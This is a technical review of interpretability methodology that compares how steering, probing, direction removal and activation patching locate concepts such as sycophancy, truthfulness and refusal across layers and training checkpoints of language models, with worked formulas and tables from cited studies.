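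Each layer needs its own direction because a concept's direction changes with depth. For the fourth step, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average logit differences. They call the slope of this line "steerability".

Removal takes the direction out of the activations. Let $u$ be the direction scaled to length 1, so that $h \cdot u$ is the amount of it in activation $h$. Setting that amount to zero also deletes whatever all texts have in common along $u$, which may be a lot. It is safer to replace it with a typical value $\mu$, such as the average for texts without the trait:

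$$h \leftarrow h + (\mu - h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Removing a concept at layer 10 deletes only what the layers up to that point have contributed to it, and later layers can add it back. A small effect may mean that the model doesn't use the concept, or that layers 11 and above supply enough of it on their own. Removal also requires prompts on which the model shows the trait, whereas steering can bring out a trait absent from the model's normal answers.

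Patching copies a whole activation from another run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard version. The researcher saves the activations from a clean prompt, runs a corrupted prompt, and overwrites one activation with the saved copy. If the answer then flips from "Rome" to the correct "Paris", the copied activation contained something that the answer depends on. For sycophancy, the two prompts could be the same question with and without the user's opinion. The usual score is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

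$$R_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{patched}}^{(\ell)} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Patching doesn't require a concept direction, so errors in extracting one can't affect it, but it transfers every difference between the two activations, not just the concept. When the patch includes the last token, $R_\ell$ always reaches 1 at the final layer, because only the output head follows and the patched activation determines its output. The layer where the curve starts to rise is therefore more informative than its peak.

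### Lining up two profiles

To compare shapes, researchers can set negative effects to zero and divide by the total:

$$q_\ell = \frac{\max(E_\ell, 0)}{\sum_k \max(E_k, 0)}.$$

The layer centre is then $\sum_\ell \ell\, q_\ell$. The table gives hypothetical steering effects in a six-layer model, with two possible later checkpoints.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
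| Earlier checkpoint | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Later, more steerable | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Later, one layer lower | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

Normalising makes the first two rows identical. This helps locate the concept, because doubling the effect at every layer doesn't change the concept's depth. But effects a hundred times smaller would also produce the same normalised curve, even if they were only noise. Setting negative values to zero makes this worse, because random variation around zero then leaves some positive shares to average.

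Adding a scale $a$ to the sliding fit for probe profiles preserves the size of the effect:

$$(\hat s, \hat a) = \arg\min_{s,\,a}\ \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_\ell \big(E_B(\ell + s) - a\,E_A(\ell)\big)^2,$$

$A$ is again the earlier checkpoint and $B$ the later one. The more steerable checkpoint gives a shift of 0 and a scale of 2, and the other gives a shift of −1 and a scale of 1. Repeating the fit on resampled prompts shows how uncertain the shift is.

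A ceiling on the behaviour score can also change the shape of the profile. If the score in the table could rise by no more than 1.2, the more steerable checkpoint would have equal effects at layers 3 and 4, and its centre would move to 3.5. Weaker steering avoids the ceiling. Tan and colleagues preferred logit differences to probabilities partly because they expected logit differences to respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

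Patching scores have a different weakness. They are divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which magnifies noise when that gap is small. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) instead reports a measure called lift, which it describes as invariant to baseline difficulty. That property matters if the task is much easier for the later checkpoint.

### Whether one layer is best for everything

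Tan and colleagues swept the layers of four chat models and found that, within each model, the best steering layer was much the same across many datasets. It was layer 13 in Llama-2-7B, layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B, layer 30 in Llama-2-70B and layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B. To check whether some behaviours steered poorly because their best layer was a different one, they repeated the sweep on the worst datasets in Llama-2-7B and Qwen. Almost all had the same best layer as before.

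If corrigibility, self-awareness and sycophancy all peak at layer 13, that is a good reason to use one steering layer per model, but the peak may show where the model is easiest to steer rather than where it represents any of these traits. Similarly, a peak that moves between two checkpoints could reflect a change in the whole model. Sweeping layers for several unrelated concepts in both checkpoints would help distinguish this from a change specific to one concept. If all the peaks move together, there is little reason to attribute the shift to sycophancy in particular.

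The agreement may also be partly due to the format, since all of these datasets used two-option questions and the same method for extracting vectors. Newer results are less uniform. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) chose layers by applying the model's output matrix to intermediate activations. In a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering toward a different entity changed the completions at the recommended layer but had no effect at the middle layer, the usual default.

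*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used open-ended answers to compare full steering sweeps with a shortlist of the layers that best separate the two classes. How well the shortlist worked depended on which tokens the vectors came from, and last-token vectors were the weakest and the least reliable for choosing a layer. For survival instinct, the three top-ranked layers in a Llama model fell 0.26 short of the best layer on a scale from 0 to 1. A Qwen model barely responded to steering at any layer, so it has no meaningful best layer for that trait. A comparison of checkpoints therefore needs to keep the token positions fixed and confirm that steering works at all.

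Training can change a causal profile even when the architecture stays the same. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on artificial reasoning tasks. In models trained to give only the answer, patching effects on comparison and sorting tasks were concentrated in layers 1 to 7. Models trained to write out their reasoning first showed no clear link between individual tokens and the final answer on these tasks. However, the researchers compared separately trained models rather than successive checkpoints, and they tracked only probe results through training.

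*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) steered a robot-control model at several checkpoints. Steering matched or improved on the unsteered performance of every checkpoint tested. However, the full sweep over layers 0 to 11 covered only epoch 1500, so the results can't show whether the best layer changed between checkpoints. Bernas and colleagues found a shift in the centre of intervention effects, but it did not concern a chosen concept.

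### Setting the strength

Activations can grow during training, as Minder and colleagues found when they compared a base model with its chat version. Suppose the typical length of an activation at one layer rises from 40 to 80. A push of length 8 is then 20% of the activation's length in the earlier checkpoint and 10% in the later one. If the push is at right angles to the activation, it turns the activation by about 11 degrees in the earlier checkpoint and 6 in the later one. Most transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them, so this angle matters more than the push's length. The later checkpoint could therefore seem less steerable only because the push was weaker relative to its activations.

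Uneven growth in activation length does more harm than even growth because it changes the shape of the profile. If activations double in length only in the upper half of the model, a push of fixed size has less effect there. The profile's centre then shifts toward the input, even if the concept hasn't moved.

The remedy is to set the strength relative to the local norm:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \rho\, N_\ell\, \frac{v_\ell}{\|v_\ell\|},$$

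where $N_\ell$ is the median length of the activations at layer $\ell$ of that checkpoint and $\rho$ is the same everywhere, for example 0.1. The median is better than the mean because a few tokens can have extremely large activations.

Another option is to leave the difference-of-means vector at its natural length, so that a multiplier of 1 moves an activation by the distance between the two class averages. This keeps activations within the range the model normally produces. But if training moves the class averages further apart, the same multiplier moves activations further. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem with vectors extracted from different versions of a dataset, and rescaled them all to the length of a baseline vector.

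With a fixed fraction of the norm, the profile shows how sensitive each layer is to a push of standard size. With the natural length, it shows how much the model's own contrast between sycophantic and honest texts matters at each layer. If the estimated shift depends on which rule the researcher uses, the evidence that the concept moved is weak.

### What later layers do to a push

A push at layer 4 of a 32-layer model passes through 28 more layers before it reaches the output, while a push at layer 28 passes through four. The extra layers can amplify the early push or cancel it. For a small push of strength $\alpha$,

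$$E_\ell \approx \alpha\, g_\ell \cdot v_\ell,$$

where $g_\ell$ is the average gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. This gradient depends on every layer above $\ell$. Training that alters only layers 25 to 32 can therefore change the measured effect at layer 10, even if the concept and its direction at layer 10 stay exactly the same.

Both checkpoints have the same number of layers, so a push at a given layer passes through equally many later layers in each, but those layers may process it differently. Kim and Lim found that layers come to depend more on the ones below them during pretraining, which suggests that the processing will often differ, at least when one of the checkpoints is early.

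The effect of steering can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate how happy or sad a short story was, from 0 to 10, after each sentence. When they added the weights of a happiness probe to the activations at a single layer, probes detected the change at that layer, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings hardly changed. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output.

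Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers correct for the intervention. But self-repair doesn't cancel every single-layer intervention, because difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model. A probe's weights only have to separate the texts, so they may include components that later layers cancel or don't use. Steering at eight layers also means intervening eight times, so some of the lasting effect may come from the greater total strength.

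Fading can distort a comparison of depth. A push near the output has fewer layers left to undo it, so strong correction lowers the early part of the profile more than the late part. If the later checkpoint corrects more strongly than the earlier one, its centre moves toward the output although the concept hasn't moved. To check for this, a researcher can measure how much of the push remains at each higher layer $k$:

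$$S_{\ell \to k} = \frac{(h_k^{\text{steered}} - h_k)\cdot v_k}{\|v_k\|}.$$

If this quantity declines at similar rates in both checkpoints, differences in correction are unlikely to explain the shift. Steering a sliding window of layers can also address the problem, but a window of eight layers is too wide to reliably detect a shift of two. The strength per layer also has to be lower to keep the total steering strength comparable.

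### Damage that looks like a trait effect

Strong steering can degrade a model's output, and the degraded output may be scored as showing the trait. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer to 20% of two-option questions. Steering that makes it choose at random raises this to 50%, which looks like a large increase in sycophancy. In open-ended answers, a steered model that only repeats the user's words may appear to agree with them.

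*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) guards against this by discarding any condition in which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. Its coarse scan varies the steering strength from −1 to +1 at each layer and picks the layer with the widest range of effects among the remaining conditions. A fixed threshold is harder to use across checkpoints, because an early pretraining checkpoint might fail it even without steering. The threshold should be relative to each checkpoint's unsteered completion rate.

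It is also useful to test both directions, because adding a real sycophancy direction should increase sycophancy and subtracting it should reduce it, whereas damage to the model tends to move the score the same way in both cases. An effect that is identical for positive and negative multipliers cancels out in the slope that Tan and colleagues use, but not in the range between the highest and lowest scores. The average slope can still hide disagreement between prompts. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, nearly half of the inputs moved in the wrong direction.

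The most direct control is a random vector of the same length. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to steer addition in two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes could detect from the activations whether a column of the sum had a 1 carried into it. At layers 16 and 24, Dalton set the activations' projection on the probe's direction to the average for the opposite case, and compared the effect with that of three random directions at right angles to it. The probe's direction had no more effect than the random ones in either checkpoint. A profile built from interventions like this would have no meaningful peak.

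### Copying activations between checkpoints

Patching can also combine two checkpoints. Both process the same prompt, and the researcher copies an activation from one into the other at a chosen layer. The receiving checkpoint's later layers then continue from that activation. As *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, this identifies where information starts to affect the behaviour during a run, but the weights that produced the information may be in other layers.

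*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) comes close to testing sycophancy this way. On prompts that suggest a wrong answer, it copies activations from a model trained to resist such suggestions into the base version of that model. On prompts that only the trained model answered correctly, copying the activation at layer 26 recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Layers 22 to 32 had the largest effects, and early layers had little effect. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because an activation near the top already contains most of the finished answer. Still, the base model's upper layers could use what the trained model had computed.

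The profile also depends on which tokens the patch covers. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between base and supervised fine-tuned checkpoints at 12 layers from 2 to 32. In Apertus, an open language model, copying fine-tuned activations into the base model only at the tokens of the text in the prompt transferred 22–46% of the difference between the checkpoints at layers 2 to 12. It transferred none from layer 14 onward, presumably because the relevant information from the text had already passed to later tokens. Patching only the last token would have given a different profile for the same pair of checkpoints.

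To find out whether the checkpoints' layers have grown apart, researchers need all four combinations of lower and upper layers. Let $y(A, B)$ be the effect on behaviour when checkpoint $A$ supplies the lower layers and $B$ the upper ones. The interaction is

$$I = y(A,A) + y(B,B) - y(A,B) - y(B,A).$$

The difference-in-differences is positive if upper layers work better with states from their own checkpoint, and zero if the source of the states makes no difference beyond each checkpoint's general strengths. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses the same kind of measure to test whether the late layers of a post-trained model depend on that model's own earlier layers.

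Dalton measured this interaction for information about carried digits, comparing the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint with the final checkpoint, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Each test used two addition problems that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a given column. Dalton copied activations from one problem into the other and measured how far the answer moved toward the digit that the changed carry would produce.

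Crossing checkpoints could disturb the model even without a change of carry. As a control, Dalton also copied activations from the same problem across the same pair of checkpoints, and subtracted that result:

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}}).$$

Dalton screened all 31 boundaries between the model's 32 layers on 16 problems, using patches of one, two or eight tokens. It ranked the configurations by the weaker of the two effects within a single checkpoint. The best ones copied eight tokens at layers 27 and 28. On 64 new problems, the layer 27 patch had a slightly negative average effect in both checkpoints and never produced the complete predicted answer.

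A smaller exploratory test on naturally written reasoning gave positive effects. It used 15 pairs of problems, with each swap made in both directions. The effects in the table are in nats, a unit of log probability.

| Boundary | SFT into SFT | SFT into final | Final into SFT | Final into final | Interaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 27 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.025 (−0.084 to 0.030) |
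| Layer 28 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.058 (−0.126 to 0.005) |

The interaction is close to zero at both boundaries. At layer 27, combinations from the same checkpoint have an average advantage over mixed ones of only 0.015 nats at the upper end of the interval, or about 5% of the average effect. On these 15 pairs, the final model's upper layers used the SFT model's activations about as well as its own.

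It is much less certain that the patches transferred the carry itself, given the failure on the controlled problems. Dalton also tried to learn which part of an activation to swap. That method did best at layer 7, where it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the SFT model and 12.5% for the final one. Another method did best at layer 27, and neither worked reliably, so the best-performing layer isn't evidence of where the model handles carries.

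### What cross-checkpoint patching could reveal about depth

Even a clean result of this kind would not show that layer 27 of one checkpoint matches layer 27 of the other. Dalton cut both checkpoints at the same layer number, so did not test layer 27 of one with layer 25 of the other, which might have worked equally well. The concept could also have formed at layer 12 in the SFT model and layer 10 in the final one, and the patches would still succeed because it would be present in both by layer 27.

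A failed patch would be just as ambiguous, because the concept's direction might have rotated or the activations might have changed in size. *Same Targets, Different Computation* also cites warnings that patching can mislead when it creates activations unlike any the model normally produces, or when it activates pathways that are otherwise dormant.

Testing for a shift requires patching between different layer numbers, because patches at matching numbers can't separate where the earlier checkpoint has finished forming the concept from where the later one still uses it. The researcher would take the activation after layer $i$ of the earlier checkpoint, insert it after layer $j$ of the later one, and record the effect in row $i$, column $j$ of a matrix, with a same-input control for every cell. If the earlier checkpoint forms the concept at layer 12, the patches should start to work at row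 12. If the later checkpoint stops using the concept after layer 20, they should stop working soon after column 20, apart from any direct effect on the output.

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) includes a small version of this test within each of two models that process audio. It takes the last token's activation from a successful run, at the layer where a probe works best, and inserts it into a failed run at various depths. Inserting it eight layers lower improved accuracy by at most 7 percentage points in either model. The study concludes that the recoverable information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. But the small improvement could also mean that the lower layers couldn't use an activation from so much higher up, or that the layers above them overwrote it.

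The matrix between checkpoints needs a comparison matrix from within each checkpoint. If moving an activation by two layers already ruins the effect inside the earlier checkpoint, the same failure between checkpoints is not evidence of a mismatch. A shift toward the input would be convincing if activations from the earlier checkpoint consistently worked best two layers lower in the later one, while patches within each checkpoint worked best with no offset. For a 32-layer model, the full matrix has 961 cells, but the 259 cells with an offset of four layers or less should be enough to find a small shift.

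## Why the best layer for reading can differ from the best layer for steering

A probe sweep and a steering sweep of the same checkpoint can peak many layers apart. If a researcher picks the layer from a probe sweep in one checkpoint and from a steering sweep in the next, the concept can appear to have moved between layers even if training changed nothing.

### What each measurement depends on

A probe works well where a layer's activations separate the two classes of text. Let $w_\ell$ be the probe's weights, $v_\ell$ the difference of means, and $\Sigma_\ell$ the covariance within each class, which describes how much texts of the same class vary and in which directions. The separation is then

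$$R_\ell = \frac{w_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\sqrt{w_\ell^\top \Sigma_\ell\, w_\ell}}.$$

$R_\ell$ depends only on the layers up to $\ell$. The effect of steering at layer $\ell$ also depends on how the layers above it process the change, so $R_\ell$ and the steering effect can peak at different depths.

A probe can read a concept at an earlier layer than the one where the model uses it, sometimes because the probe only picks up vocabulary. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as admitting an error and hiding it. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs separated the English stories with a median AUROC of 0.986. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe on an early layer could do as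 well using only the words.

A concept can also stay readable in the residual stream after earlier layers have determined the output. Steering at these later layers may have little effect because few layers remain that could respond to the change.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured reading and steering at ten depths in three chat models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness, they probed true and false answers to the same questions and scored steering by how much it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they probed restaurant and shop reviews and scored steering by the log-odds of a positive rather than a negative next word. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The steering push was a tenth of the activation's length at every layer.

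| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 18 | 0.952 | 0.117 | 0.974 | 1.065 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness shows both effects. At layer 4, a probe already reads it fairly well, but steering does nothing useful. At layer 28, the probe is still nearly at its best, but the steering effect is about 2% of its peak.

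Sentiment also reads best at layer 14, but its steering effect grows and then levels off, reaching 1.109 at layer 16 and 1.135 at layer 28. It probably differs from truthfulness because a sentiment direction can directly favour words such as "great" over "terrible", even just before the output. True answers to different questions share no such vocabulary, so a truthfulness direction has to act through later layers that use it.

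The other two models show a similar pattern. Truthfulness steered best at layer 14 in the Qwen model and layer 21 in the Gemma model, in both cases one step earlier in the sweep than the best reading layer. Sentiment steered best at a later layer than the one where it read best. In the Llama model, the two concepts steer best 18 layers apart, which counts against the suggestion from Tan and colleagues' sweeps that one steering layer can be used for every concept.

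### When a probe is accurate at every layer

In the most extreme case, probe accuracy barely distinguishes one layer from another. Billa trained probes on five families of next-word tasks in Gemma-2-2B, including arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week. The probes exceeded 93% accuracy at all 26 layers in every family.

Billa then steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate and measured how much the probability of a target word increased. Two families had too few prompts with the target answer for this test.

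| Task family | Increase at the probe's best layer | Increase at the best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Geography | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| Arithmetic | 0.113 | 0.130 |

Choosing the layer by probe accuracy failed almost completely for sequences and lost more than half of the effect for geography. It worked quite well for arithmetic, possibly by luck.

Applying the model's output matrix to intermediate activations was more informative. It first decoded the right word between layers 17 and 22, depending on the family. In four of the five families, steering at the layer where it decoded best gave more than 99% of the largest possible effect. For geography, it decoded best at the last layer, where steering gave only 0.1% of the largest possible effect, but excluding that layer solved the problem.

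According to Billa, a push raises the probability of a word only if it ends up pointing toward that word in the output matrix. For even and odd numbers, the steering direction favoured more than 13,000 other tokens over "odd", and steering had almost no effect. This explains well why steering toward a single word works best in late layers, but it is less useful for a trait such as sycophancy, which a model can express in many different words.

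### Peaks in six other models

Steering near the output can fail to change the emotional tone of longer answers. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three omni-modal models, which process text, audio and images in one residual stream. They steered the models toward joy, anger or sadness at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the generated text.

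*Refit the Probe* made a similar comparison, but instead of steering, it removed the probe's direction at each layer and recorded the loss of accuracy. Its models were fine-tuned to count open brackets. They included two sizes of Pythia, as well as Mamba-130M, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The table gives the peaks from both studies, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Number of layers | Best reading layer | Largest causal effect | Intervention |
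|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | Steering |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | Steering |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | Steering |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | Removal |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | Removal |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | Removal |

The causal peak comes before the reading peak in five of the six models. In relative depth, the three steering peaks lie between 0.48 and 0.74, while the matching reading peaks range from 0.29 to 1.00. Three models are too few to establish Wang and colleagues' claim that the steering range is an architectural invariant. If the steering peaks fell at random depths, all three would lie within a range this narrow about one time in six. The evidence from MiniCPM is especially weak because steering it toward joy at four layers at once had no clear effect. The late steering peaks for single words and for sentiment also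 lie outside the range.

Wang and colleagues also report that steering in the middle of Qwen was 26 times as effective as steering at the best reading layer, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Steering a single layer raised the joy score by 0.152 at layer 18 and by 0.021 at layer 27, a ratio of about seven. Neither ratio is precise, because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero and from the effect of a random direction.

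To explain the timing, they applied the output matrix to Qwen's intermediate activations. The word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. In their account, steering works best once the representation is stable but before the model has committed to particular words. They express this as

$$\text{steer}(\ell) \propto \max\big(0,\ \text{probe}(\ell) - \theta\big)\,\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau\big),$$

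so steering requires enough readable information and enough remaining layers. The formula predicted the exact peak in Qwen and missed by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. This is weak support, because the researchers fitted both $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model to predict a single peak. The formula also gives zero effect at the last layer, which can't be right for a direction that favours particular output words.

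### How much of the gap is a near tie

The size of the gap depends on how flat probe accuracy is across layers. In Qwen, steering worked best at layer 20 and probe accuracy peaked at layer 27, but the probe had already reached 95% of its peak accuracy at layer 20. Choosing the first layer within 5% of the peak would give no gap instead of a seven-layer one. The probes were also trained on audio or images and tested on text, so layer 27 is where emotion transfers best from those formats to text. A probe trained and tested on text could have peaked elsewhere.

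*Refit the Probe* shows that a tie in probe accuracy between layers can also change a causal result. In small models trained from scratch on brackets, probes scored exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers. For a four-layer Mamba, layer 2 was selected as the best layer with some random seeds and layer 3 with others. Removing the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by 12–14% at layer 2 but did not reduce it at layer 3. Averaging over the seeds would make this difference look like variation between models, when most of it comes from how the software broke the tie.

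The study's remedy is to use the shallowest layer that scores within half a percentage point of the best. For comparing checkpoints, this rule has the same drawback as choosing the earliest of several tied layers.

Near ties don't fully explain why the best layers for reading and steering differ. In Mamba-130M, removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points at layer 19 but by less than one point at layer 23, where the probe was best. In Pythia-410M, the largest drop was 21 points, with a standard deviation of 23 across four seeds, so the layer where it occurs is much less certain.

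The removal results also need a different interpretation from the steering results. After *Refit the Probe* removed a probe's direction from the small models, a newly trained probe almost always recovered the original accuracy, because the same information was available along other directions. The loss of accuracy therefore measures how much the model relied on that direction, and a small loss doesn't show that the model can do without the concept.

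### Different directions at the same layer

Even within one layer, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. A probe works better when it avoids directions along which texts of the same class vary widely, because that variation adds noise to its scores, but this reason doesn't apply to steering.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this with a family of directions,

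$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for variation within the classes. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the difference of means can differ from the direction fully corrected for within-class variance. Suppose the class means differ by 3 along each axis, and the variance within each class is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For normally distributed data, the difference of means $(3, 3)$ gives an AUROC of 0.91. The corrected direction, proportional to $(1/3, 3)$, gives 0.99, the best possible. The cosine between the two directions is 0.78. If the behaviour responds only to movement along the difference of means, a push along the corrected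 direction is 22% less effective than a push of the same length along the difference of means.

In the real models, probing worked best with a small $\lambda$, about equal to the average within-class variance per dimension, which gave an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ at least ten times the average variance. Sadeghi and Becker made these comparisons at a fixed side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that a direction couldn't rank higher simply by disturbing the model more.

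For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them was 27–56% stronger than the difference of means. When the probing and steering texts matched, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. Across ten depths, two concepts and three models, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe direction in 59 of 60 cases. This count includes any ties, so the two best directions may not have differed in all 59.

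For checkpoint comparisons, this is another reason to compute both directions with the same recipe, even when the layers match.

### Evidence that the two depths can coincide

The gap doesn't appear in every model. Billa also studied refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Across the layers tested, the separation between the two kinds of prompt had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect. Layers 0 to 2 already separated the prompts with 65–88% accuracy but didn't steer, while layers 8 to 15 did both well. Even in the omni-modal models, the correlation between the reading and steering profiles was positive, from 0.36 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues had set two criteria for saying that the profiles diverged. None of the models met the first, a correlation below 0.30, so their conclusion relies on the second, a distance of at least five layers between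 the peaks.

Results from the largest set of concepts suggest that a broad range of middle layers works for both reading and steering. Scherbakov and colleagues used difference-of-means vectors from their stories to search chat logs and web pages, combining scores from the middle layers. For each of the 1,036 pairs, they found at least one passage that a language model confirmed as a real example. Vectors built in the same way steered three chat models across a wide range of middle layers. At the best setting for each model, the average steering score, which covers expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, was between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2.

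The vectors seem to capture more than vocabulary at these layers. The researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten pairs and recomputed the vectors. At layer 21 of Qwen3-8B, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original. So there is decent evidence that middle layers can be good for both reading and steering. This evidence can't show that reading and steering peak at the same layer, because the steering sweep covered only the middle third of each model and would have missed a stronger effect elsewhere.

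*The Steerable Self* is closer to trait directions, since it steers the Big Five personality traits in small Llama chat models. It reports that three interventions share the same peak layers: adding a difference-of-means vector, steering with a probe, and removing a direction. Adding the vector raised the average trait score by about 25% at the best layer, but the other two didn't reliably change behaviour, so the agreement is only weak evidence about depth. The failure of probe steering at those layers fits Sadeghi and Becker's result that a good probe can be a poor steering direction.

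### Matching the same kind of depth across checkpoints

A comparison across checkpoints should therefore use either the best reading layer from each or the best steering layer from each. Mixing the two adds the distance between reading and steering layers within a checkpoint to any shift between checkpoints. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best steering layer is seven layers closer to the input than the best reading layer, so mixing them would look like a seven-layer shift even without further training.

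Measuring both depths in both checkpoints gives two estimates of movement. Let $r$ be the best reading layer and $s$ the best steering layer, with $A$ for the earlier checkpoint and $B$ for the later one. The change in the gap is

$$\Delta G = (s_B - r_B) - (s_A - r_A).$$

Suppose the reading peak, where the concept is easiest to read, moves from layer 18 to layer 15, while the steering peak, where the model is easiest to influence, stays at layer 14. The gap shrinks from four layers to one, so $\Delta G = 3$. If the steering peak moves instead and the reading peak stays put, the layers that use the concept may have changed more than those that build it. Either result is informative, but averaging the two shifts into one number would hide which peak moved.

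The change in the gap is also noisier than either shift because it combines four estimated layers. If the estimates have independent standard errors of one layer each, the standard error of $\Delta G$ is two layers, so a measured change of three layers would not be clear evidence that the gap changed. The steering peak also depends on settings such as steering strength. In Qwen2.5-Omni, reducing the strength from 12% to 8% of the activation's length moved the peak from layer 20 to layer 18.

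Some evidence suggests that reading and steering can change by different amounts between two sets of weights. Sadeghi and Becker carried directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred difference-of-means vectors kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of the probes' advantage arises because AUROC has a ceiling. On a measure of separation without a ceiling, the probes still did better in nine of the 12. Only one comparison met the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear advantage in reading. The models were also trained independently, so two checkpoints from one run could well agree much more closely.

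These six studies compare layers within a model, or one finished model with another. None tracks both the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering across successive checkpoints. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted vectors from the base and chat versions of three models, which would have allowed a first test, but ran the steering sweep only on the chat versions.

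## Comparing trait directions with and without layer matching

Most studies that compare trait, truth or refusal directions before and after training use the same layer number in both checkpoints. Some of their findings hold regardless of how the layers correspond, but others depend on the assumption that layers with the same number correspond, which the researchers did not test.

### One fixed layer through pretraining

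In the most detailed study of trait directions over training, Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They tracked humour at layer 20 and the other three at layer 16, and did not report a layer sweep. The first usable vectors came after 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. The cosine then rose steadily, with the largest steps between neighbouring checkpoints early in training.

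Sampling noise, a rotation within the layer and a change in depth could each contribute to that angle. Noise probably isn't the main cause, because vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar even though each checkpoint generated its own texts. But rotation and depth are hard to separate, because concepts in BERT and in the image classifier changed layer mostly in early training, which is also when the persona vectors turned fastest. An early vector from layer 16 might match the final model's direction at layer 13 or 19 much better than the one at layer 16, which only a comparison across layers could show.

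The researchers also used the pretraining vectors to steer OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the fully post-trained model. The table shows how many points each vector added to a trait score that runs from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Vector from the earliest usable checkpoint | Vector from the end of pretraining | The Instruct model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | +4.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Evil | +0.1 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
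| Impolite | +0.8 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +0.2 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

The claim that early vectors still steer the finished model is best supported for sycophancy, where 14 of the 15 pretraining vectors had a statistically significant effect. The earliest evil vector's effect was also statistically significant, but negligibly small. The first impolite vector to work reliably came from 2.97 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining.

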